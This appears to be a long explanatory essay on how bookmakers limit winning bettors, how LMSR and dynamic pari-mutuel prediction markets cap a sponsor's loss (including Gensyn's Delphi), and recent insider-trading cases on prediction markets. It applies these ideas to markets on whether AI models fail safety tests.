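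The first notices weren't much more specific. DraftKings told one customer that it had seen "activity indicative of indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency". Another customer's notice had the same doubled words followed by a different reason, so Edelstein (2026) concluded in *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They're Limited* that DraftKings was using a template. Most of the Fanatics notices that Legal Sports Report saw mentioned "a network of restricted users that signal potential arbitrage positions" (*MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain*). Fanatics seems to compare customers' bets with those of people it has already limited.

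Blockport reports that several bettors said bookmakers had closed their accounts instead of sending a notice. A commission spokesperson replied that the rule did not address closures, so bookmakers may be able to avoid giving an explanation by closing an account. In November 2026 the commission considered a staff memo alleging that Fanatics had failed to notify 132 customers it limited between July 29 and September 7. *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses* (2026) reports that the meeting papers announced no penalty.

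A notice that explains precisely why a bookmaker limited a customer can help skilled customers avoid detection. For example, someone who learns that the bookmaker identified them by their early bets can start betting later. However, a vague notice leaves honest customers unsure why they were limited.

### Winning without knowing anything about football

Kaunitz and colleagues wanted to know whether outsiders could beat bookmakers without predicting matches better than they do. They treated the average odds across as many as 32 bookmakers as the best available forecast, and looked for a bookmaker whose odds were well above that average. If p is 1 divided by the average odds, they placed a bet when the highest odds available were above

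1 / (p − 0.05)

The 0.05 allows for the bookmakers' margin. If the average odds are 2.00, for example, p is 50%, and the researchers would bet only at odds above 1/0.45, or about 2.22.

They first tested the method on past matches, then picked bets in real time without placing them, and finally used real money:

| Test | Period | Bets | Profit at $50 a bet | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing odds | 2005–2015 | 56,435 | $98,865 | 3.5% |
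| Odds 1 to 5 hours before the match | September 2015–February 2016 | 6,994 | $34,932 | 9.9% |
| Bets on paper | March–April 2016 | 407 | $1,128.50 | 5.5% |
| Real money | April–September 2016 | 265 | $957.50 | 8.5% |

(The last profit is 7.2% of 265 full $50 bets, although the paper gives 8.5%.)

The ten-year result probably overstates how well the method works a little, because the researchers chose 0.05 after trying other values on past data. The second test is more convincing because it used new matches. Random bets at the highest available odds made 0.2% in that test, so taking the best odds was enough to cancel the bookmakers' margin. The rest of the 9.9% came from choosing which bets to make.

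The bets on paper and with real money together returned 6.2%, but they are much weaker evidence because random betting would have done as well about one time in 11. They do show that some of the odds were hard to get, since about 30% had changed by the time the researchers checked the bookmaker's site.

Within months, bookmakers began to delay bets for "manual inspection" or refuse them. Some would accept only a small part of the usual $50 stake, in one case $1.25. The researchers stopped, partly because the bookmakers probably weren't limiting bets at random, so the bets they still accepted might have been worse. The bookmakers presumably recognised the researchers as skilled from their pattern of bets, since a profit of under $1,000 spread over several bookmakers can't have been strong evidence to any of them.

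A bookmaker could also have learned everything it learned from their bets by looking at its competitors' odds. An evaluator that lost money to traders like these would be paying for information that was already public.

### Books that accept skilled bettors

*The Better You Bet, The Sooner You're Gone* (Edelstein, 2025) names Circa and Prime as bookmakers that publish their limits, honour them, and take bets from both winning and losing customers. Such a bookmaker lets a skilled customer bet a modest amount, then changes its odds before accepting much more money.

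Suppose such a book offers 1.95 on each team in a match that looks even. A customer with a good record bets the $500 limit on the home team, whose true chance of winning is 55%. That bet costs the book about $36 on average. The book then cuts the home team's odds to 1.78 and raises the away team's to 2.16.

Other skilled bettors also like the home team, so it attracts three quarters of the next $20,000 in bets. The book would lose about $475 on these bets at the old odds, but it makes about $455 at the new ones. The correction cost the book $36 and improved its result on these bets by about $930.

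The market maker in Glosten and Milgrom's model also learns from orders, but only a little from each, because any order may come from somebody uninformed. A bookmaker that knows who is betting can change its odds a lot after one bet from a skilled customer. If it cut that customer's limit to $5, it would save the $36 but probably lose the information it gets from the customer's bets.

This kind of bookmaker earns a thin margin, so it needs a lot of betting. A 2% margin on $1 million brings in the same $20,000 as an 8% margin on $250,000. Customers who compare prices will go where the margin is thin, and they change the odds. *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* examined 150,000 ordinary bets on football results and found much worse returns on long shots. It found no such pattern in Asian handicap betting on the same matches. That market, in which one team starts with a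 notional lead, is very competitive, and its customers pay close attention to price.

Customers of a betting exchange bet against each other, so the exchange has no reason of its own to limit those who win. Gouker told the Massachusetts commission that a law allowing betting exchanges would arguably be the best answer to complaints about limits. But an exchange still needs somebody to take the other side of a skilled customer's bet.

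### The argument over limits

Every bookmaker has to refuse some bets. Skaynews' *Sportsbooks use limits to restrict sharp bettors* reports that Chris Andrews, who runs the South Point sportsbook in Las Vegas, said it wouldn't let Warren Buffett bet a billion dollars on a Chicago Bears game. DraftKings' chief executive, Jason Robins, objects to skilled bettors in general: "People who are doing this for profit are not the players we want."

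British law allows bookmakers to take that view. Nobody has a right to bet, and Rhodes points out that successful bettors have no special protection against discrimination. The law firm Wiggin argues in *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed* that a bookmaker needn't give its reasons for restricting customers, particularly if it has warned them that it might.

Bookmakers can also argue that limits protect casual customers, who would otherwise get worse odds to cover the losses to skilled ones. In the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes 9.30.25 OPEN* (2025), a commissioner asked about Australian rules on minimum and maximum bets, and Gouker replied that bookmakers would react and might make the product worse for casual bettors. Bookmakers with thin margins show that limits aren't the only way to offer decent odds, though not every bookmaker could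 attract enough betting to copy them.

Skilled bettors mostly accept that a bookmaker can cap the bets it takes, but they complain that bookmakers advertise for customers and then turn away winners without explaining why. Kaunitz and colleagues compared this to bait advertising, in which a shop advertises goods it doesn't intend to sell. Edelstein asked bookmakers to publish their limits, let every customer bet up to a guaranteed amount, and say in advance what behaviour will lead to restrictions.

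Kenneth Fuchs of Caesars Digital said, "We're not banning customers for beating us," according to InGame. This is hard to accept as a description of the whole industry, because in the Massachusetts data, customers who beat the closing price tend to have lower limits. However, people who use arbitrage or courtsiding can also beat the closing price, and the commission's analysis did not separate them from people who are good at predicting games.

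### What an evaluator can borrow

A sponsor can cap everyone's bets equally instead of limiting only the people who win. Suppose the sponsor sells "Yes" and "No" contracts at 50 cents each on whether a model will fail a safety test, and each correct contract pays $1. If 20 people take part and each may spend up to $500, the sponsor can lose at most $10,000.

The cap must be high enough to make research worthwhile. If a tester would have to spend $2,000 in time and computing to find out for certain whether the model will fail, a profit of $500 is not enough, and the cap would have to be $2,000 for the tester to break even. If the research would leave the tester only 75% sure, the expected profit would be half the stake, so the cap would have to be $4,000.

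A cap also has to apply to a person's total position, because a limit on each bet can fail when someone bets repeatedly. In 2025 a DraftKings employee wrongly marked a baseball player as not taking part, and a customer placed 27 combined bets at inflated odds. The stakes averaged $480, but the customer was due $934,148. Massachusetts refused to let DraftKings cancel the bets (Dorson, 2025, *Massachusetts To Require Operators To Inform Patrons If, Why They Are Limited*).

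Bookmakers commonly accept only small bets when they first post odds, then larger ones nearer the start of the event, after early bettors have corrected the worst mistakes in the odds. An evaluator could also raise limits over time, but someone who is the only person to know that a model will fail might wait for the higher limit. People who think others know too have more reason to trade at once. Rising limits therefore suit questions that many people can investigate. If only one or two people could give the warning, the sponsor should probably offer the full limit from the first day.

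A cap doesn't work if one person can open several accounts, and Rhodes worries that restrictions encourage customers to do this. Massachusetts allows each person one account per bookmaker and requires bookmakers to verify identity, but these checks can't show who is really making the bets. The sports commentator Bill Simmons said on a podcast in August 2026 that an acquaintance in Massachusetts had placed bets for him through his own FanDuel account. According to *FanDuel Voided Bill Simmons's Bets After He Admitted Proxy Betting* (Tupikova, 2026), FanDuel counted 22 bets worth $21,800 and later cancelled bets.

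Simmons was trying to get around a rule about location, but an engineer who had reached a cap could ask friends to trade in the same way. An evaluator should budget for one well-informed person using several people's caps. Identity checks may also deter employees who fear their employer will learn that they traded.

Excluding winners would defeat the purpose of the market. In the pricing model with 10% of traders informed, a house needed roughly 100 orders to become 88% sure of an event that was going to happen. It would need about 360 if it banned half of the informed traders, and it would learn nothing from any number of orders if it banned them all. The banned traders may also take their knowledge elsewhere. In another column, Edelstein (2025) wrote that bookmakers' limits bothered him less now that he could use prediction markets.

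A sponsor could still keep records on its traders, as a bookmaker does, and use them to decide whose limits to raise. A trader who regularly buys weeks before bad news comes out deserves a higher limit. One who always buys a minute before is probably just reading the results page faster than the sponsor, and the bookmaker's delay is enough to deal with that. If the sponsor holds every order for ten minutes when new results are due, it can update its price first and avoid paying for news it was about to read.

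## Automated market makers with a capped loss

A cap on each trader's stake limits the sponsor's loss only if the sponsor also limits the number of traders. An automated market maker uses a formula to quote a price at all times, and takes the other side of every trade. It can cap the sponsor's total loss however many people trade.

The best-known formula is the LMSR, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. A US defence research agency funded a market on Middle East events that would have used it, but a "media firestorm" ended the project, according to Pennock's *A Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Market for Hedging, Wagering, and Information Aggregation* (2004).

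### How the LMSR sets a price

Suppose exactly one of n outcomes will happen, and a share in outcome i pays $1 if that outcome happens. Let qᵢ be the number of shares in outcome i that traders hold. The LMSR combines these numbers in a cost function:

C(q) = b · ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C, and a seller receives the amount by which the sale lowers it. The sponsor chooses b. With a larger b, it takes more shares to move the price. The price of a very small purchase of outcome i is

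pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

These prices always add up to 1, so people can read them as probabilities. Before anyone trades, each outcome costs 1/n. Buying one outcome raises its price and lowers all the others in proportion. The cost of an order depends only on where the prices start and end, so a trader who splits a large order into small ones, as the insider in Kyle's model does, saves nothing.

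For a trader who buys one outcome and moves its price from p to r, the formulas become simpler:

cost = b · ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

profit if the outcome happens = b · ln(r/p)

Take a "Yes" or "No" market on whether a model will fail a safety test, with b at 14,427 and both prices at 50 cents. An engineer thinks the model has a 70% chance of failing and has to decide how far to push the "Yes" price:

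| New "Yes" price | Cost | Profit if the model fails | Average profit, if 70% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60¢ | $3,219 | $2,630 | $875 |
| 70¢ | $7,370 | $4,854 | $1,187 |
| 80¢ | $13,219 | $6,781 | $781 |

The engineer earns most by moving the price to exactly 70 cents. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) gives the average profit as b times the relative entropy (a standard measure of difference) between the trader's probabilities and the market's. A trader who will trade only once therefore does best by being honest, whatever they believe.

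### Why the loss has a limit

Before trading starts, each of the n terms inside the logarithm equals 1, so C is b · ln n. By the time trading closes, traders have paid in C(q) − b · ln n altogether. If outcome i happens, the sponsor owes qᵢ dollars, and its loss is

qᵢ − C(q) + b · ln n

C(q) is always larger than qᵢ, because the sum inside the logarithm includes e^(qᵢ/b), which on its own would make C equal to qᵢ, and the other terms are all positive. The loss is therefore less than b · ln n, whichever outcome happens and whatever trades people made.

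The price formula implies that the sponsor's loss is b times the natural logarithm of the winning outcome's final price divided by its starting price. In the engineer's market, the maximum loss, b · ln 2, is $10,000. If the price of the "fail" outcome ends at 70 cents, the sponsor loses $4,854 when the model fails and gains $7,370 when it passes. The sponsor loses nearly all of the $10,000 only when traders have become almost certain of the right answer.

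Somebody who rigs the test can still take no more than the budget from the sponsor, but can also take money from other traders.

### Delphi's first markets

Gensyn, which builds a network for running machine learning on many people's computers, opened a test version of its market platform Delphi in December 2025, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). In the first markets, users traded on which of several language models would win a benchmark. Gensyn's *What is Delphi?* explains that they used test tokens that they could not spend elsewhere. Gensyn chose the LMSR because it expected few traders in each market, and an exchange where traders have to find each other can go for long stretches without any offers.

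Gensyn's *Overview of LMSR Market Design for Delphi* (2025) uses an example with 10 models and a loss budget of 40,000 tokens. Dividing the budget by ln 10 gives b, which is about 17,372. Each model's shares start at 0.10 tokens, and a share in the winner pays one token.

A trader who already knows which model will win can profit by buying until the price reaches about 0.99, where a share plus the 1% fee costs one token. The trader spends about 78,171 tokens on about 117,997 shares and makes a profit of about 39,826, nearly the whole budget. The fee reduces that profit by only about 782.

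(Gensyn's report gives b · ln(r/p) as the rough cost of moving a price from p to r. That is the profit if the model wins. Here it would put the cost at 39,826 tokens, about half of what the trader has to find.)

Not everyone who knows the winner will have 78,171 tokens, but most of the profit comes from the first, cheap shares. A trader with 5,000 tokens, about 6% of that amount, can move the price from 0.10 to about 0.33 and make roughly 20,500 tokens, which is half the budget. But anyone reading the price would then think the winner had a one in three chance, even though the trader was certain. A sponsor might have to lend a poorly funded engineer money to trade with to learn everything the engineer knows.

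### When fees don't cover the loss

Gensyn planned to let outsiders put tokens into a shared fund, the vault, which would cover the market maker's losses and collect the trading fees. (During the test, Gensyn supplied all the money itself.) Its report gives a rule for how much trading would make this worthwhile:

break-even turnover = loss budget / fee rate

With a budget of 40,000 tokens and a 1% fee, fees cover the greatest possible loss once turnover reaches 4 million tokens. The report's example uses turnover of 8 million, which brings in 80,000 in fees and leaves the vault 40,000 ahead even after that loss. Gensyn calls this a heuristic for choosing b and the fee, and warns that it doesn't guarantee a profit.

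The trader who knew the winner used up nearly the whole budget with a turnover of only 78,171 tokens. The vault would need about 50 times as much turnover, or 4 million tokens, to recover its loss, and this would have to come from people who change their minds or disagree. If the price of one model rises from 0.10 to 0.50 and falls back, the two moves produce 20,422 tokens of turnover and 204 in fees, so it would take 196 such swings to reach 4 million.

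Gensyn's *LMSR (Logarithmic Market Scoring Rule)* argues that competitions produce trading in both directions because new evidence keeps arriving. That is plausible when a benchmark has several rounds and the lead changes. But if the first trader has already seen the scores, the price jumps once and other traders have much less reason to move it back.

A higher fee wouldn't solve this. Someone who knows the winner will never pay more than one token for a share, including the fee, and the vault must pay out one token for it. The vault therefore can't profit from these shares at any fee, and a high fee drives away the people whose trading was supposed to cover the loss. An outsider who put tokens into the vault would be betting that few insiders trade. An evaluator should assume that it will spend the budget, and not count on any fee income.

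### Delphi's switch to dynamic pari-mutuel markets

Gensyn relaunched Delphi in April 2026 as a platform where people create markets on any topic, starting with invited creators. Gensyn had also changed the pricing. According to its *Building Delphi*, whoever funds an LMSR market "often loses money", which is workable when a platform pays for a few chosen markets but not when it has many small ones. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the code for the new design the same month. Gensyn's *On-Chain Methods* lists the LMSR only for a separate test network, where AI agents compete.

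The new design is based on horse-race betting. In an ordinary pari-mutuel pool, the winners share all the money bet. In an example from Pennock, bettors put $800 on A and $200 on B. If A wins, each dollar on A returns $1.25 before the racetrack's cut. The track can't lose, but a dollar bet on the first day earns the same as one bet a minute before the race. Anyone who expects more news will therefore wait, so the odds contain little information until the end.

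Pennock's dynamic version makes people buy shares whose price rises with demand, so early buyers get more shares for their money. The winning shares then split the pool. With y "Yes" shares and n "No" shares, a common version uses these formulas:

money in the pool = √(y² + n²)

price of a "Yes" share = y / √(y² + n²)

payout per "Yes" share if "Yes" wins = √(y² + n²) / y

probability of "Yes" = y² / (y² + n²)

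The probability is the price divided by the payout. A buyer with that chance of winning would break even on average if trading stopped at that price.

Suppose a creator deposits $141 and receives 100 shares on each side. A "Yes" share costs 71 cents and would pay $1.41, which implies a probability of 50%. If informed traders then buy "Yes" until the market is nearly certain, the payout falls towards $1. When "Yes" wins, the creator gets back at least $100 and so loses at most $41. If the market had instead put "Yes" at only 25% and "Yes" won, each "Yes" share would pay $2 and the creator would make $59. Delphi's formula may differ, but Gensyn describes the same arrangement, in which creators keep a position in the market, can lose only part of their deposit, and often profit.

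Other traders, including some who were right, bear the rest of the loss. Someone who buys a "Yes" share for 71 cents at the start would make a profit of 71 cents if the probability stayed at 50% and "Yes" won. If an insider later pushes the probability to 99%, the early buyer's profit falls to 30 cents because part of the pool goes to the insider's new shares. Under the LMSR, every winning share pays $1 no matter how many shares the market maker has sold.

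By default, Delphi charges traders 2% of the amount traded, and the creator receives three-quarters of that fee, or 1.5% of the amount traded, according to Gensyn's *Create a Market*. A creator who lost the full $41 would need about $2,760 of trading, nearly 20 times the deposit, to recover the loss from fees.

The prediction site Manifold Markets once used the formulas above. According to Grugett's *A brief technical overview of Manifold Markets’ Dynamic Parimutuel (DPM) betting system*, the site also counted $100 of imaginary money when it calculated share purchases, but not when it paid winners. This made early prices harder to move, at no cost to anyone. Manifold later stopped using the design for "Yes" or "No" questions but kept it for questions where users supply their own answers.

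The switch saves less than it seems to for a sponsor that wants experts to trade. If only experts take part, as a group they can win at most the creator's $41. Any further gain has to come from another expert, who has reason to refuse the trade under the no-trade theorem. To attract experts, the sponsor would have to deposit more, and it would again be paying for the information itself.

### Trading at once, waiting and bluffing

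A dynamic pari-mutuel market also gives people a reason to hold back what they know. In *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, Chen, Reeves and colleagues consider a trader who expects somebody with perfect information to trade later. That person will buy so many winning shares that the payout per share falls to $1, so the first trader should buy only while the price is below their own probability. The price is the square root of the market's probability, so a trader who thinks "Yes" has an 80% chance stops buying at $0.80, when the market's probability is only 64%.

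A trader who thinks "Yes" has a 65% chance won't buy in a market that starts at 50%, because the first share costs 71 cents. This is a serious fault in a market that stays open until benchmark results are published, since the last traders will know the answer by then.

Under the LMSR, a trader who thinks an outcome is 80% likely and has only one chance to trade moves the price straight to 80%. Traders who can trade several times may do better by waiting or misleading others, depending on how their information is related.

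In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen and colleagues give the example of customers trying to tell whether a manufacturer used good or bad materials. Each customer knows only whether their own purchase broke in the first month. For a given quality of materials, whether one purchase breaks doesn't affect whether another does. Testers who each try a different random set of prompts on the same finished model are in much the same position. Their results provide overlapping information, so whoever trades first earns the most from the overlap.

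In the other kind of case, separate facts combine to decide the outcome. Suppose two traders each see a different coin, and the market is on whether both coins landed heads. If the first trader bets honestly, the second learns the first coin from the price and then knows the answer. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains that the second trader in effect sees both pieces of information, which is why the first can profit by misleading rather than revealing. The same might happen in a market on which of two companies' models will score higher, if an engineer at each company knows only their own model's score.

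With b at $1,000 and both traders honest, the average profits are:

| What the traders know | First trader | Second trader |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a separate test result that is right 80% of the time | $193 | $126 |
| Each has seen one of two fair coins | $216 | $347 |

Chen and colleagues proved that in the first kind of case, trading honestly at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which nobody could gain by doing something else. In the second kind, honest trading is not an equilibrium.

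The two coins show how a bluff works. The "Yes" price starts at 25 cents, and the first trader sees tails, so the coins can't both be heads. The trader could make $288 by buying "No" until the "Yes" price is almost zero, or could pretend to have seen heads by buying "Yes" up to 50 cents, which loses $405. If the second trader has heads and believes the bluff, they buy "Yes" up to, say, 99 cents. The first trader then buys "No" and makes $4,605. The second trader has heads half the time, so the bluff makes $1,897 on average after subtracting the $405 loss.

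The sponsor loses $288 either way because its loss depends only on the final price. When the bluff succeeds, the second trader loses $3,912. Capping the sponsor's loss doesn't protect honest traders from bluffs, and they may not come back.

The second trader should expect the first to bluff sometimes. In a simplified version where the first trader can only be honest or pretend to have heads, Chen and colleagues found an equilibrium in which honesty and bluffing earn the same. For fair coins, their formula implies that a first trader with tails bluffs one time in three, so when the first trader signals heads, a second trader with heads moves the price to only 75 cents. Even if both coins are heads, the price stays there until the first trader returns. A sponsor who reads the price before then will be less sure than it could be, and may be badly misled if the first trader bluffed.

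The problem is worse if there is no last round. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen and colleagues showed that with information like that in the coin example, there is no equilibrium in which traders reveal everything they know after a finite number of trades. They proposed a discounted LMSR, in which later trades earn and lose less, and proved that its price approaches the fully informed price at an exponential rate. In the coin example, making the last trade count for half as much would reduce bluffing from one time in three to one in 15.

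A sponsor could also let each person trade only once, since traders always do best by being honest on their last trade. But that rule fails if people can open second accounts, and it stops honest traders from correcting themselves.

All these results assume that traders know how likely each piece of information is and reason perfectly about each other. Real traders may bluff less because they can't tell whether anyone will believe them. Chen and colleagues report mixed evidence from experiments and field studies of ordinary prediction markets, where some attempts at manipulation moved prices and others failed.

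### How much to spend, and when

Like a stake limit, the budget has to be large enough to pay for research. If the price starts at 50 cents, a budget of $2,000 just covers $2,000 of research that leaves the tester certain of the answer. If the research leaves the tester only 75% sure, the budget has to be about $10,600, and the tester has to stake the same amount. The sponsor still loses only $2,000 on average, because it sometimes wins the tester's stake, but it has to keep the whole budget in reserve.

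A small b is enough when people already have the information and need only a modest reason to reveal it. An engineer who has seen the test results, for example, has no research to pay for. But a small b also lets anyone move the price cheaply. With a tenth of Delphi's example budget, it would cost about 7,817 tokens to push any model's price from 0.10 to 0.99, and a company might pay that to make its model look like the winner.

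A sponsor could start with a small b and raise it as people trade. If it charges a 2% fee, $100,000 of trading pays for an extra $2,000 of loss budget, so the sponsor's maximum loss stays the same. Dynamic pari-mutuel markets also become harder to move as they grow. In the example above, pushing the probability from 50% to 60% costs $17 when there are 100 shares on each side and $1,669 when there are 10,000. However, both approaches put most of the money into popular questions. A market on a narrow question about one model's safeguards, with five well-informed traders, would stay small even though that question might be the one the evaluator most wants answered.

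If the sponsor changes b during trading, it also has to adjust the share counts used in the formula so that the price does not change. Without that adjustment, doubling b would lower a "Yes" price of 70 cents to 60 without a trade, and the first person to notice could buy at the sponsor's expense.

Even then, the extra risk depends on the current price. Adding $3,000 to the greatest possible loss raises b by about 4,330 when "Yes" and "No" both cost 50 cents, but by only about 1,000 when one costs 95 cents and the other 5. The increase is smaller in the second case because the sponsor would owe much more if the unlikely outcome happened.

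Releasing the subsidy in stages makes sense if the information doesn't exist yet. For a model still in training, the sponsor might add money after each new version, when testers have something new to study. The sponsor shouldn't announce the dates, because traders may wait for them, just as they may wait for stake limits to rise. Opening a separate market for each version would be simpler, and would avoid adding money when the price is already lopsided.

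If the model is finished and people may already know its weaknesses, the sponsor should offer the full budget on the first day. It could then reduce b over time, as the discounted LMSR in effect does, which makes waiting and bluffing less profitable. But anyone who discovers a flaw late then earns less for reporting it, so this is a poor choice if the sponsor expects testers to need several months.

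The sponsor also has to add up the budgets of all its markets, because one person can use the same information to profit in several of them at once. If a sponsor runs five markets on the same model's safety tests with $10,000 in each, a single leaked test report could cost it nearly $50,000. Gensyn planned to compare Delphi's vault with the combined maximum loss of every open market, and to reduce b, limit order sizes or stop opening markets if the vault became too small.

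## Insiders in markets on AI companies

A capped loss limits how much informed traders can take from a sponsor, but the sponsor still has to decide whether to let them trade. AI companies and US prosecutors have begun to punish employees who use what they learned at work to bet on public markets.

### The OpenAI and Google cases

After OpenAI dismissed an employee in early 2026, it reminded the others not to use confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". Gizmodo also reports that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. A wallet is an account on a blockchain, the kind of public ledger on which Polymarket records trades. Wallets carry no names and one person can open several, so the 60 could belong to a handful of employees. Some could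 also belong to outsiders who guessed well.

In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with insider trading. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, he had access to an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" and traded on Polymarket as "AlphaRaccoon" shortly after viewing company data. Prosecutors allege that he risked $2,754,092 between October 15 and December 4, 2025, and made about $1.2 million, a 44% return.

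Google is an AI company, but the bets described in ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) were about what people searched for. If the allegations are true, other traders lost about $1.2 million, and the public could at best have learned some search rankings seven weeks early.

### What the law forbids

The main federal rule is Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which the CFTC modelled on the anti-fraud rule for shares. *Beware the "Duty Free Zone"* (Croke Fairchild, 2026) explains that the CFTC reads it as forbidding people to trade on important confidential information in breach of a duty of trust to the source of that information. Knowing more than other traders is legal. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rule creates no general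 duty to disclose what one knows. For example, a grain company can trade on what it knows about its own grain stocks, but its accountant can't.

Lawyers disagree about how well this rule fits prediction markets. David Miller, the CFTC's enforcement director, called it a "myth" that insider trading law doesn't apply to them, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFTC Warns Against Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* (2026). The lawyer Tamara de Silva argues the opposite in *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet* (2026).

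On September 2, 2026, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), which quotes a Wired report, the lawyers argue that his bets weren't swaps, the kind of financial contract the prosecution says they were. They say that if a bet on the year's most-searched person is a swap, a charity raffle is one too. They don't flatly deny that he profited from Google's internal information.

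They also argue that US law doesn't apply to an Italian in Zurich who used a platform closed to Americans and formally run from Panama, and that the search data had no commercial value to Google. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December.

The argument about commercial value would help few people at AI laboratories. Google may gain nothing from keeping a list of popular searches secret, but a competitor would pay to know the release date or test scores of an unreleased model. A trader's location could matter more, since laboratories and evaluators employ people in many countries. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* think the case may clarify how far US agencies can police foreign traders.

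A court may answer the swap question sooner in the case of Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier accused of making more than $400,000 on Polymarket by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say he helped plan the operation. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers call the bets gambling. *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026) reports the prosecutors' reply that the contracts "are inherently economic" and therefore swaps.

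The judge, Margaret Garnett, seemed unconvinced by the defence in October. She said the core of the alleged crime was an official's use of secret information and "the swap is just part of it" (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet ...*). She left the swap question for the trial, which began with jury selection on December 7.

Fisher (2026) reports in *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet on Nicolás Maduro's ouster* that federal appeals courts disagree about whether such contracts fall under federal commodities law, and that New York sued Polymarket in September for running an "illegal, unlicensed gambling operation". The engineer accused of cheating these markets' users is making much the same argument as the states that want to shut the markets down. If that argument succeeds, Rule 180.1 may not cover the contracts.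 Prosecutors could still bring wire fraud charges, which require a scheme to take money or property by deceit but don't require a swap.

### How the exchanges enforce their rules

US regulators expect exchanges to do most of the policing. Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) calls this "exchange-first" enforcement and notes that it suits the exchanges' commercial interests, because they need uninformed users to keep trading. An exchange's rules can also prohibit trades that the law allows, and Levin and colleagues advise traders to check both the rules and the law.

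Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates, bans insider trading and punishes it with fines and suspensions. It gave a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast a two-year suspension. According to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*, the editor also had to give up $5,397.58 in profits and pay a $15,000 penalty. If that penalty were typical, someone expecting the same profit would come out ahead on average if the chance of getting caught were below about 26%. The suspension and the risks of job loss and prosecution make the trade less attractive. In an advisory reposted by Mondo Visione, the CFTC said it had full authority over illegal trading on any exchange it regulates, even where the exchange has already acted.

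Polymarket's users must agree not to trade on inside information, as Garnett pointed out in court. This promise is harder to enforce because the platform's main market has pseudonymous wallets and is outside the US system of regulated exchanges. Federal prosecutors brought the charges against Van Dyke and Spagnuolo, who both allegedly traded on Polymarket.

From January 29, 2027, regulated exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. That should make it easier to compare traders with a company's staff list, though it probably won't help with wallets on a foreign platform. (On December 4, 2026, the CFTC also approved the final version of its proposed rule on event contracts, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).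 The rule concerns activities such as war, terrorism and gaming.)

JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* reports that in March the CFTC's staff suggested exchanges could reduce insider trading through information-sharing arrangements and official data sources. A laboratory could, for instance, give Kalshi a list of employees who know a launch date. But if the laboratory sent the list only when a launch was close, anyone at the exchange who saw it would learn that the launch was close and could bet on it. A permanent list of everyone with access to unreleased models would reveal less.

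### How much informed trading there is

The court cases involve a few people. Researchers have used Polymarket's public trading records to estimate how common informed trading is. These records show every trade but not who made it.

Mitts and Ofir (2026) studied more than 210,000 pairs of a wallet and a market it traded in. According to Nechepurenko's *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), they scored each pair on how large the bet was compared with other people's and for that trader, how profitable it was, how soon before the event it came, and whether the trader bet consistently in one direction. Mitts and Ofir estimated that traders made about $143 million in anomalous profit between 2023 and early 2026.

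Nechepurenko's *ForesightFlow* (2026) reports that the suspicious trades won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above the rate expected by chance in Mitts and Ofir's test. That is strong evidence against pure luck, but it can't show that the traders had inside information. Some may have been good forecasters, and the score used to identify suspicious trades counts profit, so winning trades were more likely to be flagged.

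It is also unclear how widely the profit was spread. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that 210,718 pairs looked suspicious, whereas the other two papers give that number as the total examined. If all 210,718 were suspicious, they made only about $680 each on average.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2026) asked whether Polymarket's prices are accurate because of the crowd or because of a small informed group. They used the complete trading history from 2023 to 2025, which covers 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading. For each account, they simulated the history 10,000 times, keeping the events, trade sizes, prices and times but choosing at random whether the account had bought or sold in each event. They classified an account as skilled if its real profit was higher than in at least 95% of the simulations.

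Gómez-Cram and colleagues classed only 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners. Orders from these accounts predicted both the next price movements and the final results, so they concluded that this minority drives most of the improvement in prices. Another 29% of accounts made money without passing the test for skill, and about two thirds lost money. The other traders therefore contribute little to accuracy, but their money attracts the skilled ones.

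A test at the 5% significance level will label some unskilled accounts as skilled by chance, so the 3.14% is weak evidence by itself. The better evidence is that 44% of the accounts that looked skilled in one set of events also passed the test in another set. The comparable figure for managers of share funds is roughly 10% in published studies.

As Nechepurenko points out, the test can't distinguish a trader who is skilled at pricing basketball bets from one who has seen military plans. It also covers only accounts that traded in at least ten events, so it misses the typical insider, such as an employee who opens an account to bet on one product launch.

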